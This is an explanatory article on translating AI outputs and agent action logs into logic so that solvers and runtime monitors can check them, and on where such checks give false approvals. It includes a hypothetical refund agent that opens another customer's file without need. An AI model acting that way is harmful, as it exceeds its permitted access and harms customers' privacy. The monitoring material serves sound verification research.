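# Representation lifting: translating AI outputs into logic and symbolic summaries so that they can be checked

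## How an output is translated and then checked

Representation lifting means translating an AI system's output, such as an answer, a chain of reasoning or a record of actions, into a notation with exact rules so that a program can check it. The notation may be a logical formula, a small state machine or a statement in a language for mathematical proofs. A program can settle many questions about such notations as reliably as it does arithmetic, but it cannot do this for questions about English prose. "Representation lifting" is a descriptive name, and researchers speak of autoformalisation (putting natural language into a formal language by machine), semantic parsing, abstraction or runtime verification, depending on their field. Most of the outputs come from large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and in most current systems a language model also does the translating.

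### A refund policy in logic

Suppose an online shop's refund policy has two rules: a customer who returns an item within 30 days of purchase gets a refund, and one who returns it later does not. A customer tells the shop's chatbot that she bought a kettle 40 days ago, that it arrived 25 days ago, and that she wants to return it today. The chatbot replies that she can have a refund.

The translator, whether a person or a model, first chooses the atomic facts, meaning the single values or yes-or-no statements that the formulas will use. Two are enough here. Let d stand for the number of days since purchase and R for "the customer gets a refund". With an arrow for "if ... then" and ¬ for "not", the whole case comes to four lines:

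- Rule 1: d ≤ 30 → R
- Rule 2: d > 30 → ¬R
- The customer's situation: d = 40
- The chatbot's answer: R

A solver is a program that searches for values that make every formula in a set true. It finds no such values for these four formulas, because d is 40, so rule 2 makes R false, but the chatbot's answer requires R to be true. The answer therefore contradicts the policy, and the system correctly marks it invalid.

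Now suppose the translator gets one word wrong and describes d as days since *delivery*, an easy mistake when the customer has mentioned both dates. Both rules look the same as before, but the customer's message now yields d = 25. Rule 1 gives R, so the chatbot's answer follows from the translated policy, and the system certifies it as valid, with a proof. The solver's logic is correct, but the policy it applied is not the shop's. A verdict of "valid" on a wrong answer is called a false approval.

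A set of formulas is *satisfiable* if some assignment of values makes all of them true, and *contradictory* otherwise. Premises *entail* a claim if the claim is true under every assignment that makes the premises true. Solvers usually test entailment by adding the negation of the claim to the premises and searching for an assignment that makes them all true. If none exists, the premises entail the claim. With the mistaken reading of d, no assignment satisfies the two rules together with d = 25 and ¬R, so R follows.

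Many answers fit neither verdict. If the customer had not said when she bought the kettle, both R and ¬R would be consistent with the rules, and the right verdict would be that the policy and the known facts do not determine the answer. A system that looks only for contradictions would not flag the chatbot's "yes".

Contradictory premises entail every claim, because no assignment satisfies them and so none can serve as a counterexample. If the translator miswrites 30 as 20 in rule 2, rule 1 gives R and rule 2 gives ¬R for a customer at day 25, and the solver will "prove" any claim about her, including both "yes" and "no". A well-designed system therefore tests first whether the premises are satisfiable. In a related case, called *vacuous truth*, an "if ... then" formula is true because its condition is false. Rule 1, for example, holds for a customer at day 40 whatever the shop does with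 her kettle.

### Translating, checking and carrying the verdict back

In the kettle example, the translator put the policy, facts and answer into formulas, the solver computed a verdict on them, and the system applied that verdict to the chatbot's English sentence. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind built around language models, for logic puzzles and exam questions. A model writes the problem in a symbolic language, a deterministic solver works out the answer, and an interpreter turns the result back into words. Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Their system also feeds the solver's error messages back to the model so that it can repair its formulas. This helps when the solver cannot run a formula, for instance because no "for all" or "there is" governs one of its variables,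 but it does not help in the kettle example, where the formulas run without errors.

The return step is often trivial because a fixed rule maps "entailed" to "true". Pan and colleagues give a harder case, in which the solver returns convertible 1, tractor 2, minivan 3, and the interpreter has to map 1 to the oldest. The result applies only to the claims that were translated. If the chatbot had also promised free return postage and the translator had left that out, "valid" would apply only to the refund.

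The checker must be *sound* and the translation must be *faithful*, and each has to be shown separately. A sound checker never certifies a property that the formulas do not have. Soundness is a mathematical property of the checker's rules of inference, so a proof of it holds for every input, though the program that implements the rules can still contain bugs. A faithful translation has the same content as the original. Faithfulness has to be shown for each translation, and a proof about the checker cannot establish it.

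*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, by Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, defines formalisation as translating an informal expression into a well-formed formal one that is equivalent *according to a stated criterion*. The definition needs a criterion because formal languages are usually less expressive, so the translator has to decide which parts of the meaning matter. A computer cannot apply the criterion directly because it concerns meaning, so researchers use a test that a computer can run. For a puzzle such as "All squares have four sides. All four-sided things are shapes. Are all squares shapes?", the usual test compares the solver's answer with the known correct one. A wrong translation can pass by luck, since there are only three possible answers (true, false, uncertain). Mensfelt and colleagues conclude that a fully formal and automatic check of equivalence appears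 impossible even in principle, because one side of the comparison is informal.

Conventional formal verification has a version of the same problem. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns "yes" or "no" with a counterexample, a run that breaks the property. The property is the *specification*, the formal statement of what the system must do, and engineers find good specifications hard to write even for circuits and ordinary software. Neural networks are also hard to model because they have thousands of parameters or more (today's have billions). Lifting a single output avoids modelling the network, but the checker's verdict applies only to the one answer or record of actions it checked.

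### The target languages

The choice of formal language fixes what the checker can examine. The forms in common use run from bare statements to machines with probabilities.

| Target form | What it can express | One-line example |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | Whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not", "if" | Opened → ¬Refund |
| First-order logic | Objects and their properties, "for all", "there is" | ∀x (Square(x) → FourSided(x)) |
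| SMT formula | Logic together with numbers, lists, text strings | d ≤ 30 → R |
| Temporal logic on finite traces | Order in time | always (request → eventually deliver) |
| Proof assistant (Lean, Isabelle) | Mathematical statements and their proofs | if n mod 8 = 7 then n mod 4 = 3 |
| Program verifier (Dafny) | Conditions that code must meet on every run | ensures payout <= price |
| Finite automaton | States and the moves between them | "logged out" goes to "logged in" on a correct password |
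| Markov chain | Moves with probabilities | from "searching", 0.9 to "found" and 0.1 to "stuck" |

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether formulas can all be true together when they involve arithmetic or data structures as well as yes-or-no facts. Pan and colleagues used Microsoft's Z3 as their SMT solver and matched a different solver to each kind of problem. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) goes further by treating the syntax of the formal language as something to adjust to improve the model's performance.

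Temporal logic is the usual language for checking agents, the AI systems that act through tools or robots. The full record of an agent's actions and observations is its *trajectory*. A *trace* reduces the trajectory to a sequence of steps, each labelled with the atomic facts true at that step. Four operators describe order in a trace. "Always p" holds if p is true at every step from the present one on, and "eventually p" holds if p is true now or at some later step. "Next p" holds if p is true at the following step. "p until q" holds if q comes true at some step and p is true at every step before it. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) gives the standard abbreviations, in which "eventually p" is short for "true until p" and "always p" is short for "not eventually not p".

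Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, use the example of a delivery agent with two obligations. Whenever there is a request, it must eventually deliver, and whenever its battery is low, it must charge at the next step. On a trace where the battery never runs low, the agent meets the second obligation vacuously. The verdict "compliant" is correct, but it is no evidence that the agent would charge if it had to. Fionda and colleagues compute which observations are sufficient for a verdict. Here, the explanation for the charging rule is that the battery was never low, which shows a reader that the trace did not test whether the agent would charge.

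A second subtlety arises at the end of a trace. If the battery runs low at the last step, there is no next step in which to charge. *LeanLTL* (2025) distinguishes a strong "next", which is false at the end of a trace, from a weak one, which is true there. Fionda and colleagues use the strong form, so any trace that ends on a low battery is a violation. With the weak form, the same trace would meet the charging obligation. The English rule, that charging must immediately follow a low battery, does not specify which form is meant, so the translator has to choose and may not notice doing so. Temporal logic in its original form avoids the issue because its traces are infinite. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand the notation, illustrates this original form with a lift that must eventually come to every floor where someone presses the call button.

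Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle are programming languages for mathematics. A person or a model writes the statement and the proof, and the proof assistant checks that each step follows. The example in the table began as a school problem that asks how many girls would be left over in rows of four if seven are left over in rows of eight. The translation correctly drops the girls and the rows, since only the remainders matter. Dafny does similar checking for code. A model writes a program with conditions on its inputs and results, and the verifier tries to prove that the program meets them.

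Finite automata and Markov chains are better suited to behaviour than to text. An automaton with three states can express the rule that a user must log in before any data access. It starts in "logged out", moves to "logged in" on a correct password, and moves to "violation" if data access happens first. A Markov chain attaches a probability to each move, and the checker computes the chance of reaching a bad state. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that 13 use temporal logic as their formal basis, while only one uses probabilistic models. They consider the scarcity of probabilistic models a gap because language models behave randomly.

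### From logical grammar to language models

Mensfelt and colleagues trace the wish to put language into exact form to Aristotle's syllogisms. Around 1970 the logician Richard Montague wrote grammars that assigned a logical formula to every sentence in a fragment of English. Attempto, a controlled English project that began at the University of Zurich in the 1990s, instead restricted writers to a subset of English that a program could translate without ambiguity. Engineers checked software against temporal logic formulas, which few people could write correctly, so in 1999 Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of specification patterns, which are templates such as "A must come before B" for engineers to fill in. Runtime monitoring developed alongside this work. A monitor built from a formula runs beside a program and raises an alarm when the program's trace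 violates the formula. Templates are still used in tools such as NL2LTL, reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, which has a language model sort each English instruction into one of a fixed set of patterns.

The word "autoformalisation" was first used in 2018, in work on mathematics, and researchers began using large language models for the task a few years later. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) gave Codex, a model trained largely on program code, a few worked examples and had it translate competition problems into Isabelle. Of 150 translations they inspected by hand, 38 were perfect. This was surprising because the largest library of Isabelle proofs made up less than 0.18 per cent of the model's training data, and almost no texts paired English with Isabelle. In one case Codex translated "there is no function f such that ..." as a mathematician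 would, by assuming that f exists and making a contradiction the goal of the proof. Syntax or type errors affected 20 translations, and 46 failed to match a concept in the problem with its formal definition. For example, Codex made up a name for "linear function". A proof assistant detects syntax errors on its own, but it can accept a translation that misreads a concept. Models have improved greatly since 2022, though Dantas and colleagues still find that the formulas are well formed far more often than they are correct.

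### Asking a second model instead

The main alternative to lifting is to ask another language model for a verdict, without using a formal language. A model judge accepts any requirement a person can put into words, including ones such as politeness for which nobody has a good formula. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) noted that the practice also scales cheaply and that the judge can explain its verdicts. The paper found that judges tended to favor whichever answer came first and could prefer a longer answer to a better one.

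Language models that judge outputs directly are now strong competitors to formal checkers. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave 18 models 2,458 outputs, each with one concrete requirement, and compared their yes-or-no verdicts with human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on requirements that the output met and its accuracy on those it did not. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on research reports, with 94.7 per cent against a human reference score of 94.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best on records of coding agents at work, with 89.4 per cent against 90.5. A formal checker with a careless translator could easily do worse. But the judges still made mistakes. In one case, the requirement was that the assistant not reveal its hidden instructions. A user asked for a secret key,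 and the assistant refused but cited the hidden rule by name. The judge wrongly passed the output because the refusal was proper.

Adding judges helps less than one would expect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three frontier models from different companies which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim estimate that the three models provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

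Lifting still has some of this weakness, because the translator is usually a language model too and can misread a policy as a judge would. But a judge interprets the policy again for every answer, whereas the shop translates its two rules once and keeps the result, so someone can review it. A reviewer who sees "d: days since delivery" beside a policy that counts from purchase can fix the error before any customer writes. Amazon sells a service that works on this principle. The facts in each conversation still need a new translation every time, and reviewing the rules does not catch errors in those translations.

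The two methods can also be combined. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) adds mechanical tests to the review of mathematical translations. One test substitutes numbers into the formal statement and compares the results with the source. Another checks for statements that are true only vacuously. These tests caught errors that every model judge in the experiments missed. Translations that pass can still be wrong, often because the formal statement covers a narrower range of cases than the original.

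## What theory says survives translation and abstraction

Every summary and almost every translation into logic drops some information. Whether a verdict on the result also holds for the original depends on what was dropped and which property the checker tested. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for circuits and programs. Much of what they proved also applies to an agent's trajectory, because a log of actions can be as exact as a program, but it applies much less to English.

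### Originals that share a summary

An abstraction map, h, assigns a summary to each trajectory. Several trajectories can have the same summary, and the *inverse image* of a summary is the set of all trajectories that h maps to it. A checker that has only the summary cannot tell which trajectory in this set occurred. If all of them have a property, the original has it too, and if none do, the original lacks it. If only some do, no checker can determine from the summary alone whether the original has the property.

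Suppose the shop from the kettle example stores the week in which a customer asks for a refund, counted from the purchase, but not the day. Week 4 covers days 22 to 28, so the customer is within the 30-day limit. Week 6 covers days 36 to 42, so she is too late. Week 5 covers days 29 to 35, so she could be on either side of the limit. A cruder map that stores only "30 days or fewer" or "more than 30" works for every customer. It would stop working if the shop moved to a 14-day limit, so whether a summary is good enough depends on the property being checked. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, a 2000 paper by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, gives the general condition. An atomic formula *respects* h if it has the same truth value in any two states that h merges.

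In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot built such ideas into a general theory, abstract interpretation. It uses one map from a set of concrete behaviours to an abstract description, and another from a description back to all the behaviours that fit it. Applying the first map and then the second may add behaviours but never loses any. Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, calls an abstraction sound if no conclusion from it is wrong about the concrete program, and complete if it leaves out nothing that matters to the specification. Unsound abstractions lead to false approvals, and incomplete ones to false alarms.

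The interesting questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. According to Cousot, an automatic tool can fail by running forever, being unsound or raising false alarms. This limit does not apply to a single finished trajectory, because a checker can step through its finite trace and evaluate a temporal formula on it in bounded time. Any uncertainty about the verdict therefore comes from the summary or the formula.

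### Merging the states of a model

Much of the theory comes from model checking, in which a program explores every state that a circuit or communication protocol can reach and looks for violations of a temporal formula. Real designs have too many states for this, so engineers merge them. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) describes a system by its states, its starting states and the moves between them. A map h merges concrete states into abstract ones. The abstract model can move from abstract state A to abstract state B if some concrete state in A can move to one in B, and it can start in A if A contains a concrete starting state.

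Every run of the original then has a matching run in the abstract model, step by step. The abstract model may also have runs with no match in the original, because it can enter A by a move into one state in A and leave by a move out of another. The abstract model *over-approximates* the original, meaning it has all of the original's behaviour and possibly more.

A universal property is one that must hold on every run, such as "the agent never pays twice". If h never merges states that differ on the facts in the property's formula, then any run of the original that broke the property would have a matching abstract run that broke it too. So if no abstract run breaks the property, no run of the original does. If an abstract run does break it, the formula "may or may not be false in the original system", as Clarke and colleagues write.

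The paper from 2000 gives the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, so it always returns to red. An abstraction might merge green and yellow into a single state, "go". Because the real light can move from green to yellow, the abstract light can move from "go" to "go", so it can stay there forever. A checker would report that the light may never turn red again. This counterexample is *spurious*, since no run of the real light corresponds to it.

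Clarke and colleagues eliminate spurious counterexamples by repeatedly refining the abstract model. When the checker finds a counterexample in the abstract model, the tool tries to replay it in the original. If the replay succeeds, the tool reports a real error. If it fails, the tool finds the first point in the counterexample that no real run can reach by following it, splits an abstract state there to eliminate the counterexample, and checks again. For properties whose counterexamples are paths or loops, the procedure always ends with a real error or a proof. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells), which earlier tools had failed to verify, it found a subtle error after three refinements.

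In the 1994 paper, Clarke and colleagues note that the abstract model gives the right answer for failures as well as successes if the merging fits the program's operations. For example, whether a sum is odd depends only on whether each of the two numbers is odd, so if a program only adds, a checker can run it on "odd" and "even" instead of the numbers. Clarke and colleagues used abstractions like this one to verify an arithmetic circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

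Over-approximation works less well when a system's environment is hard to describe. Seshia and colleagues consider a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where engineers may not even be able to list the variables that matter. A model that covers everything other drivers might do would probably produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless in practice.

An *under-approximating* model contains some or all of the original's behaviour and nothing else. Any violation in the model is therefore also a violation in the original, but the absence of violations proves nothing about behaviour the model leaves out. Ordinary testing works this way, and Cousot does not count debugging as a sound verification method because it leaves out some executions.

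### One trace and two summaries

A summary of a single trajectory can also err in either direction. Suppose the shop gives its chatbot tools for looking up orders and paying refunds, and one case takes eight steps. The table compares the full trace with two summaries. One only omits steps. The other lists every action that may have happened in each stretch of the trace, perhaps because the log shows which tool the agent called but not what it did with the tool.

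| Step | What the agent did | Summary that omits steps | Summary of what may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read the message | read the message | read the message, look up the order |
| 2 | looked up the order | look up the order | (same stretch) |
| 3 | looked up the order | | (same stretch) |
| 4 | looked up the order | | (same stretch) |
| 5 | got a manager's approval | | get approval, pay the refund, send an email |
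| 6 | paid the refund | pay the refund | (same stretch) |
| 7 | opened another customer's file | | open or edit another customer's file, close the case |
| 8 | closed the case | close the case | (same stretch) |

The summary with omissions proves that the agent paid the refund, because every step in it happened. It also proves that a look-up came before the payment, because leaving steps out does not change the order of the rest. It cannot prove that the agent never deleted an order, because a deletion could be among the missing steps. A checker that treated this summary as the whole trace would falsely approve the claim that the agent never opened another customer's file, although the agent opened one at step 7.

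A checker can prove from the summary of what may have happened that the agent never deleted an order, because none of the lists includes deletion. It cannot prove that the agent paid the refund, which is only one of three possibilities for steps 5 and 6. It correctly flags a possible intrusion into another customer's file, but also raises a false alarm about a possible edit of that file. Someone can resolve both flags by opening the log at step 7, much as the refinement loop goes back to the original model.

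Some properties can't be verified from either summary. "No refund until a manager approves" is true of the full trace, and it combines an absence (no refund so far) with a presence (an approval). The summary with omissions leaves out the approval, so a checker that took it as complete would report a violation. The other summary puts both actions in one stretch without their order, so a checker can't tell whether the property holds. Omitting steps can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed violations, depending on the formula.

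Each summary depends on a guarantee about how it was produced. The first must contain only actions that happened, and the lists in the second must cover every action that happened. A program that filters a complete log can provide either guarantee, but a language model that summarizes in its own words provides neither, because it can omit or invent actions. How often hidden steps change a verdict in practice has to be measured by experiment.

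### Repeated steps and the word "next"

In the table, steps 2 to 4 are identical. Temporal logicians call such repetition *stuttering*. Leslie Lamport argued in 1983, in *What Good Is Temporal Logic?*, that a specification should not depend on how many steps an implementation takes while nothing relevant changes, and so should not use the "next" operator. A summary that merges each run of identical steps into one preserves the truth value of formulas built from "always", "eventually" and "until". Doron Peled and Thomas Wilke proved a converse in 1997, that any temporal formula whose truth value doesn't depend on how often steps repeat has an equivalent without "next".

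On the full trace, "no payment until approval" is true if an approval comes at some step and no payment comes before it. Merging the three look-ups removes neither the approval nor any payment and doesn't change their order, so the formula stays true. The same argument works for more complicated formulas, one operator at a time.

When a rule uses "next", checking it on a collapsed trace can produce a false approval. The delivery agent in the previous section had to charge at the next step whenever its battery was low. Suppose its trace is "low, low, charge". The agent broke the rule because it didn't charge right after the first "low", but the collapsed trace, "low, charge", complies. Checking a limit on consecutive retries would fail in a similar way, because collapsing removes the retries that the rule counts.

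The theorem also assumes that the merged steps agree on every atomic fact in the formula. If an agent looks up orders for three customers and the translator labels each step only "look up", the steps appear identical. Merging them loses no further information, because the labels already omit the order numbers.

### What a finite trace can settle

The discussion so far assumes that the agent has finished. A monitor that runs while the agent is still working can check only the beginning of a trace, which could continue in many ways. In 2006 Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart defined three verdicts for such monitors. A formula is *true* if every possible continuation satisfies it, *false* if none does, and *inconclusive* otherwise.

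In the refund case, "the agent never opens another customer's file" is inconclusive through step 6 and false from step 7 on, whatever the agent does afterward. If the agent had not opened such a file, the verdict would have stayed inconclusive for as long as the agent could still act, so a monitor can refute a "never" property but cannot confirm it in advance. The opposite holds for "the agent eventually pays the refund", which becomes true at step 6 and could not have been refuted by any finite wait before then. "No payment until approval" becomes true at step 5, but would have become false if the payment had come first.

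For some formulas, a monitor never reaches a verdict. Suppose an agent runs indefinitely and must eventually answer every request. After any finite number of steps, a new request could still arrive and go unanswered forever, or the agent could answer everything from then on. Engineers often add a deadline to such a rule, such as ten steps, so that a monitor can report a violation as soon as the deadline passes without an answer.

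Once an agent has stopped for good, every formula in finite-trace logic is either true or false of its full trace. An inconclusive verdict can therefore mean that the agent is still running and its later actions could settle the formula, in which case the monitor can wait. It can also mean that the summary left out a detail, in which case someone has to go back to the log. If a system reports only "unknown", the person who has to act on the verdict can't tell whether to wait or check the log.

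### Describing everything an agent can do

A company may want a short description of what an agent can do, not only of what it did once. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) gives exact conditions for such a description. It starts from two logical theories of the same agent, one detailed and one high-level, which both list the conditions and effects of every action. A *refinement mapping* connects the two theories. In the paper's example of a courier carrying a shipment, the high-level action "deliver" stands for the program "unload, then get a signature", and the high-level fact "delivered" stands for "unloaded and signed". If a log contains an unloading but no signature, a summary that reports a delivery is wrong under this mapping.

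Banihashemi and colleagues use "sound" to describe a relation between the two theories, which differs from the soundness of a checker. The high-level theory is a *sound* abstraction if every situation the detailed theory allows has a counterpart in the high-level one. Counterparts must agree on all high-level facts and keep agreeing as each side matches the other's actions. So if the high-level theory guarantees that a plan works, the detailed theory guarantees that there is some way to carry it out. In a *complete* abstraction, every situation the high-level theory allows has a counterpart in the detailed one, so if the detailed theory guarantees that a high-level plan can succeed, the high-level theory guarantees it too.

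The abstraction in the courier example is sound but not complete. In the detailed theory, shipment 123 is an express shipment, and express shipments may not take the road that route B uses. The high-level theory bars priority shipments from route B but contains no fact about whether 123 is a priority shipment. It therefore allows a plan that sends 123 by route B, although the detailed theory rules that plan out. The high-level theory's guarantees are reliable, but it allows some things that cannot happen. Adding the missing fact and a full list of the routes makes the abstraction complete as well.

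Proving soundness means showing three things from the detailed theory. First, the translated starting facts hold. Second, each high-level action is available exactly when the program that implements it can run. Third, the action has the effects that the high-level theory describes. The second and third conditions must hold after every sequence of high-level actions, however the agent carries them out. The proof requires someone to write down exactly what each detailed action needs and changes, which is feasible for a fixed set of software tools but much harder for an agent with a web browser.

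Language models can propose abstractions of this kind. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o formal descriptions of small planning problems and asked for simpler versions. One task was to merge "enter username" and "enter password" into "log in", and another was to drop the view from a hotel booking. The model made almost no errors when it only had to drop a parameter, but it did worse when it had to merge alternatives or sequences. It handled actions better than the facts that go with them. A plan validator and human experts examined the output, but nobody proved the abstractions sound. The model did not have to supply a refinement mapping, which is needed to state the conditions for soundness.

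Merging also affects probabilities, which matter for Markov chains. In *Abstracting Probabilistic Models*, Belle (2018) starts from a model in which a student's grade on an easy course is equally likely to be 7, 8, 9 or 10. If 7 and 8 become "OK" and 9 and 10 become "good", each new grade has a probability of one half, and the merged model gives exact answers to any question about these two grades. Other mergers require more information than the original probabilities. Suppose 90 per cent of computer science courses are hard and 80 per cent of physics courses are easy. If the two subjects are merged into "science", the chance that a science course is hard also depends on how many courses each subject has.

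### When both sides are programs

All the guarantees so far assume that the original has an exact meaning. Programs do, and even a language model's translation of a program can come with a proof. *Verified lifting* translates a program into a more abstract language and proves that the two versions are equivalent. *Verified Code Transpilation with LLMs*, by Bhatia, Qiu and colleagues, presents LLMLift, a system in which GPT-4 writes both the translation and the key part of the proof.

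One of their examples is a C++ program that blends two images. It goes through the images row by row and pixel by pixel, adds the two values at each position and subtracts 255. GPT-4 receives this program together with definitions of the operations available in the target language, written in Python because models have seen a great deal of Python. It proposes a single expression: add the two matrices, then subtract 255 from every entry. The system has to prove that

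for every input σ, S(σ) = T(σ),

where S is the source program and T the translation.

A solver cannot try every size of image, so it needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each pass. For the blending program, the invariant is that after i rows the output equals the short expression applied to the first i rows of both images. Once the loop has gone through all the rows, the invariant gives the equality to be proved. GPT-4 also writes the invariant. Fixed rules then turn everything into formulas for an SMT solver. If the proof fails, the system discards the attempt and queries GPT-4 again, up to a set number of queries. If the proof succeeds, further rules produce the final code, which here is the one line a + b - 255.

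LLMLift translated and verified 44 of 45 programs for distributed computing, all 10 for network hardware, and every program in two collections for numerical arrays, one of 60 and one of 23. Earlier tools, which searched for translations without a language model, managed 40, 10, 57 and 23 respectively, and most of them needed over a thousand lines of hand-written guidance for the search. The result matters for lifting in general because GPT-4 did not have to be reliable. The solver rejects wrong translations, so each one wastes only a few seconds.

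Bhatia and colleagues' LLMLift handles only functions that return a value and change nothing else. This rules out most agent actions, which are meant to change something. It also excludes programs with pointers or objects, which are hard to verify. The proof depends on the Python definitions of the target operations. If someone defined matrix addition wrongly, the solver would prove equivalence to the wrong operation. LLMLift does not prove that the definitions match what the target language does, so somebody has to compare the two.

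### Why nobody can prove that a formula matches an English text

Now let S be the shop's refund policy in English and T the two rules in logic. Proving that S(σ) = T(σ) for every customer σ requires a definition of S(σ), the verdict for each customer under the English text. No agreed definition exists, because English grammar and usage leave room for disagreement about whether "within 30 days of purchase" includes the thirtieth day, or whether an online purchase happens at the order or at the payment. A proof of faithfulness would have to start from settled answers to all such questions, and writing those answers down exactly produces another formalisation. One can prove the logical rules equivalent to that formalisation, but proving that it matches the English raises the same problem.

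Montague's grammars have the same problem. One can prove that a translation follows the grammar, but not that the grammar gives each sentence the meaning speakers give it, because that depends on the speakers. Controlled languages such as Attempto come closer to avoiding the problem, because their designers decide what each sentence means and writers agree to follow the rules. But a writer may still use a permitted sentence to mean something other than what the rules assign to it.

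The argument is older than language models. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith described a false alarm in 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack. He argued that a program can meet its specification and still do the wrong thing, because the specification rests on a model of the world that leaves things out, in this case the moon. A proof relates the program only to that model, so it can't show that the model matches the world. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer made the more contested argument that proofs apply to programs as abstract objects, whereas a running program is a physical process whose behaviour only observation can establish. Fetzer's point applies to the solver in a lifting system, which could have a bug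 or run on faulty hardware. Smith's point applies to the translation, and it is the more serious worry because translators fail far more often than solvers do.

Defenders of formal methods can accept most of this and still value a guarantee of the form "if the translation is faithful, the answer follows from the policy." With that guarantee, a reviewer has to check only the translation, rather than the facts, the reading of the rules and every step of reasoning. People can also gather evidence that the translation is faithful by reading the formulas, trying them on cases with known answers, or translating them back into English and into logic again to see whether the meaning is stable. These checks don't prove that the translation is faithful, but most of engineering relies on evidence of this kind.

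The strength of this reply depends on the case. For the kettle, reading four formulas takes about as much care as judging the chatbot's answer directly, so the proof saves almost no work on a single question. It saves a lot when many rules interact and one review of them covers every question. The reply also assumes that somebody does the review. People may skip it when they see a "proved valid" label, and then the doubt is as large as before and harder to notice.

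Trajectories contain some facts that a program can extract exactly and others that require interpretation. When a log records that the agent called the payment tool with the amount 40, a program can extract the atomic fact "paid 40" directly from that record. When the fact is "the customer agreed" or "the agent warned her about the fee", a person or a model has to infer it from the conversation. The theorems about omitted steps, merged states and repetition hold only for traces whose labels are right.

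### The arithmetic of translation errors

If faithfulness is a matter of evidence, it comes in degrees, and small error rates accumulate. Suppose a formula needs ten atomic facts and the translator gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, independently. The chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. With twenty facts it falls to 67 per cent. To get all ten right 95 per cent of the time, the translator must get each one right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

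Real errors are seldom independent. If they cluster in confusing texts, more translations are entirely correct than if the errors were independent. If all ten errors, each with a 2 per cent chance of occurring, always occur together, 98 per cent of translations are entirely correct. The share is lowest, at 80 per cent, when no two errors ever occur in the same translation.

Not every translation error changes the verdict. If the translator writes that the customer bought her kettle 41 days ago instead of 40, she is still too late, but if it writes 25, the verdict changes. If only three of the ten facts affect the outcome in a given case, the chance that all three are right is 0.98³, or about 94 per cent, so the verdict is correct more often than the whole translation is. This is a reason to measure wrong verdicts and wrong translations separately, because an error that is harmless in one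 case can produce a false approval in another customer's case, where the outcome depends on the fact that was wrong.

A common remedy is to have several models translate the same text and to accept the result only if they agree. Suppose three models each make an error 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in one case in 8,000 (0.05³). They make the same mistake at most that often, since three wrong translations may differ. If their errors coincide completely, they make the same mistake 5 per cent of the time, at least 400 times as often, and the second and third models catch no errors.

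Even a rare common cause of error can remove most of the benefit of using three translators. Suppose each translator still makes mistakes on 5 per cent of texts overall, but 1 per cent of texts mislead all three into the same mistake, for example because a customer mentions both a purchase date and a delivery date. If their remaining errors are independent, all three share a mistake in about 1 per cent of cases, roughly 80 times as often as under full independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found correlated errors among model judges, which makes such common causes plausible for translators too, though judging and translating are different tasks.

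If three translators are each right on 95 per cent of texts and their errors are independent, all three are right on about 86 per cent, and they disagree on nearly all the rest, which a person can then look into. If their errors coincide fully, they agree on every text, including the 5 per cent they get wrong. Very high agreement can therefore mean that the translators are excellent or that they all fail in the same way. Telling these apart requires texts for which somebody already knows the right formula.

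## Experiments on answers and chains of thought

Researchers have used logic puzzles to measure lifting since 2023 because the puzzles have known answers, so correct results are easy to count. A correct answer is weaker evidence of successful lifting than a correct formula is. In some systems, a model writes the problem as logic and a solver derives the answer. In others, the model reasons in English and a checker examines the steps afterwards.

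### Letting a solver derive the answer

Pan and colleagues tested Logic-LM on five collections of problems, including puzzles about made-up creatures and questions from the American law-school admission test. On average, it raised accuracy by 39.2 per cent over asking the model for only an answer, and by 18.4 per cent over *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Even with GPT-4, then the strongest model available, the system got fewer than half of the law-school questions right.

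*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has the model write only the constraints of a problem, and a solver looks for values that meet them. The model therefore doesn't have to work out the solution steps, as it would to write an ordinary program. On a hard subset of school arithmetic problems, SatLM beat program-writing by 23 points. The solver can also help detect some bad translations. If a puzzle has exactly one answer, constraints that contradict each other or allow several answers must be wrong, and the system can then decline to answer.

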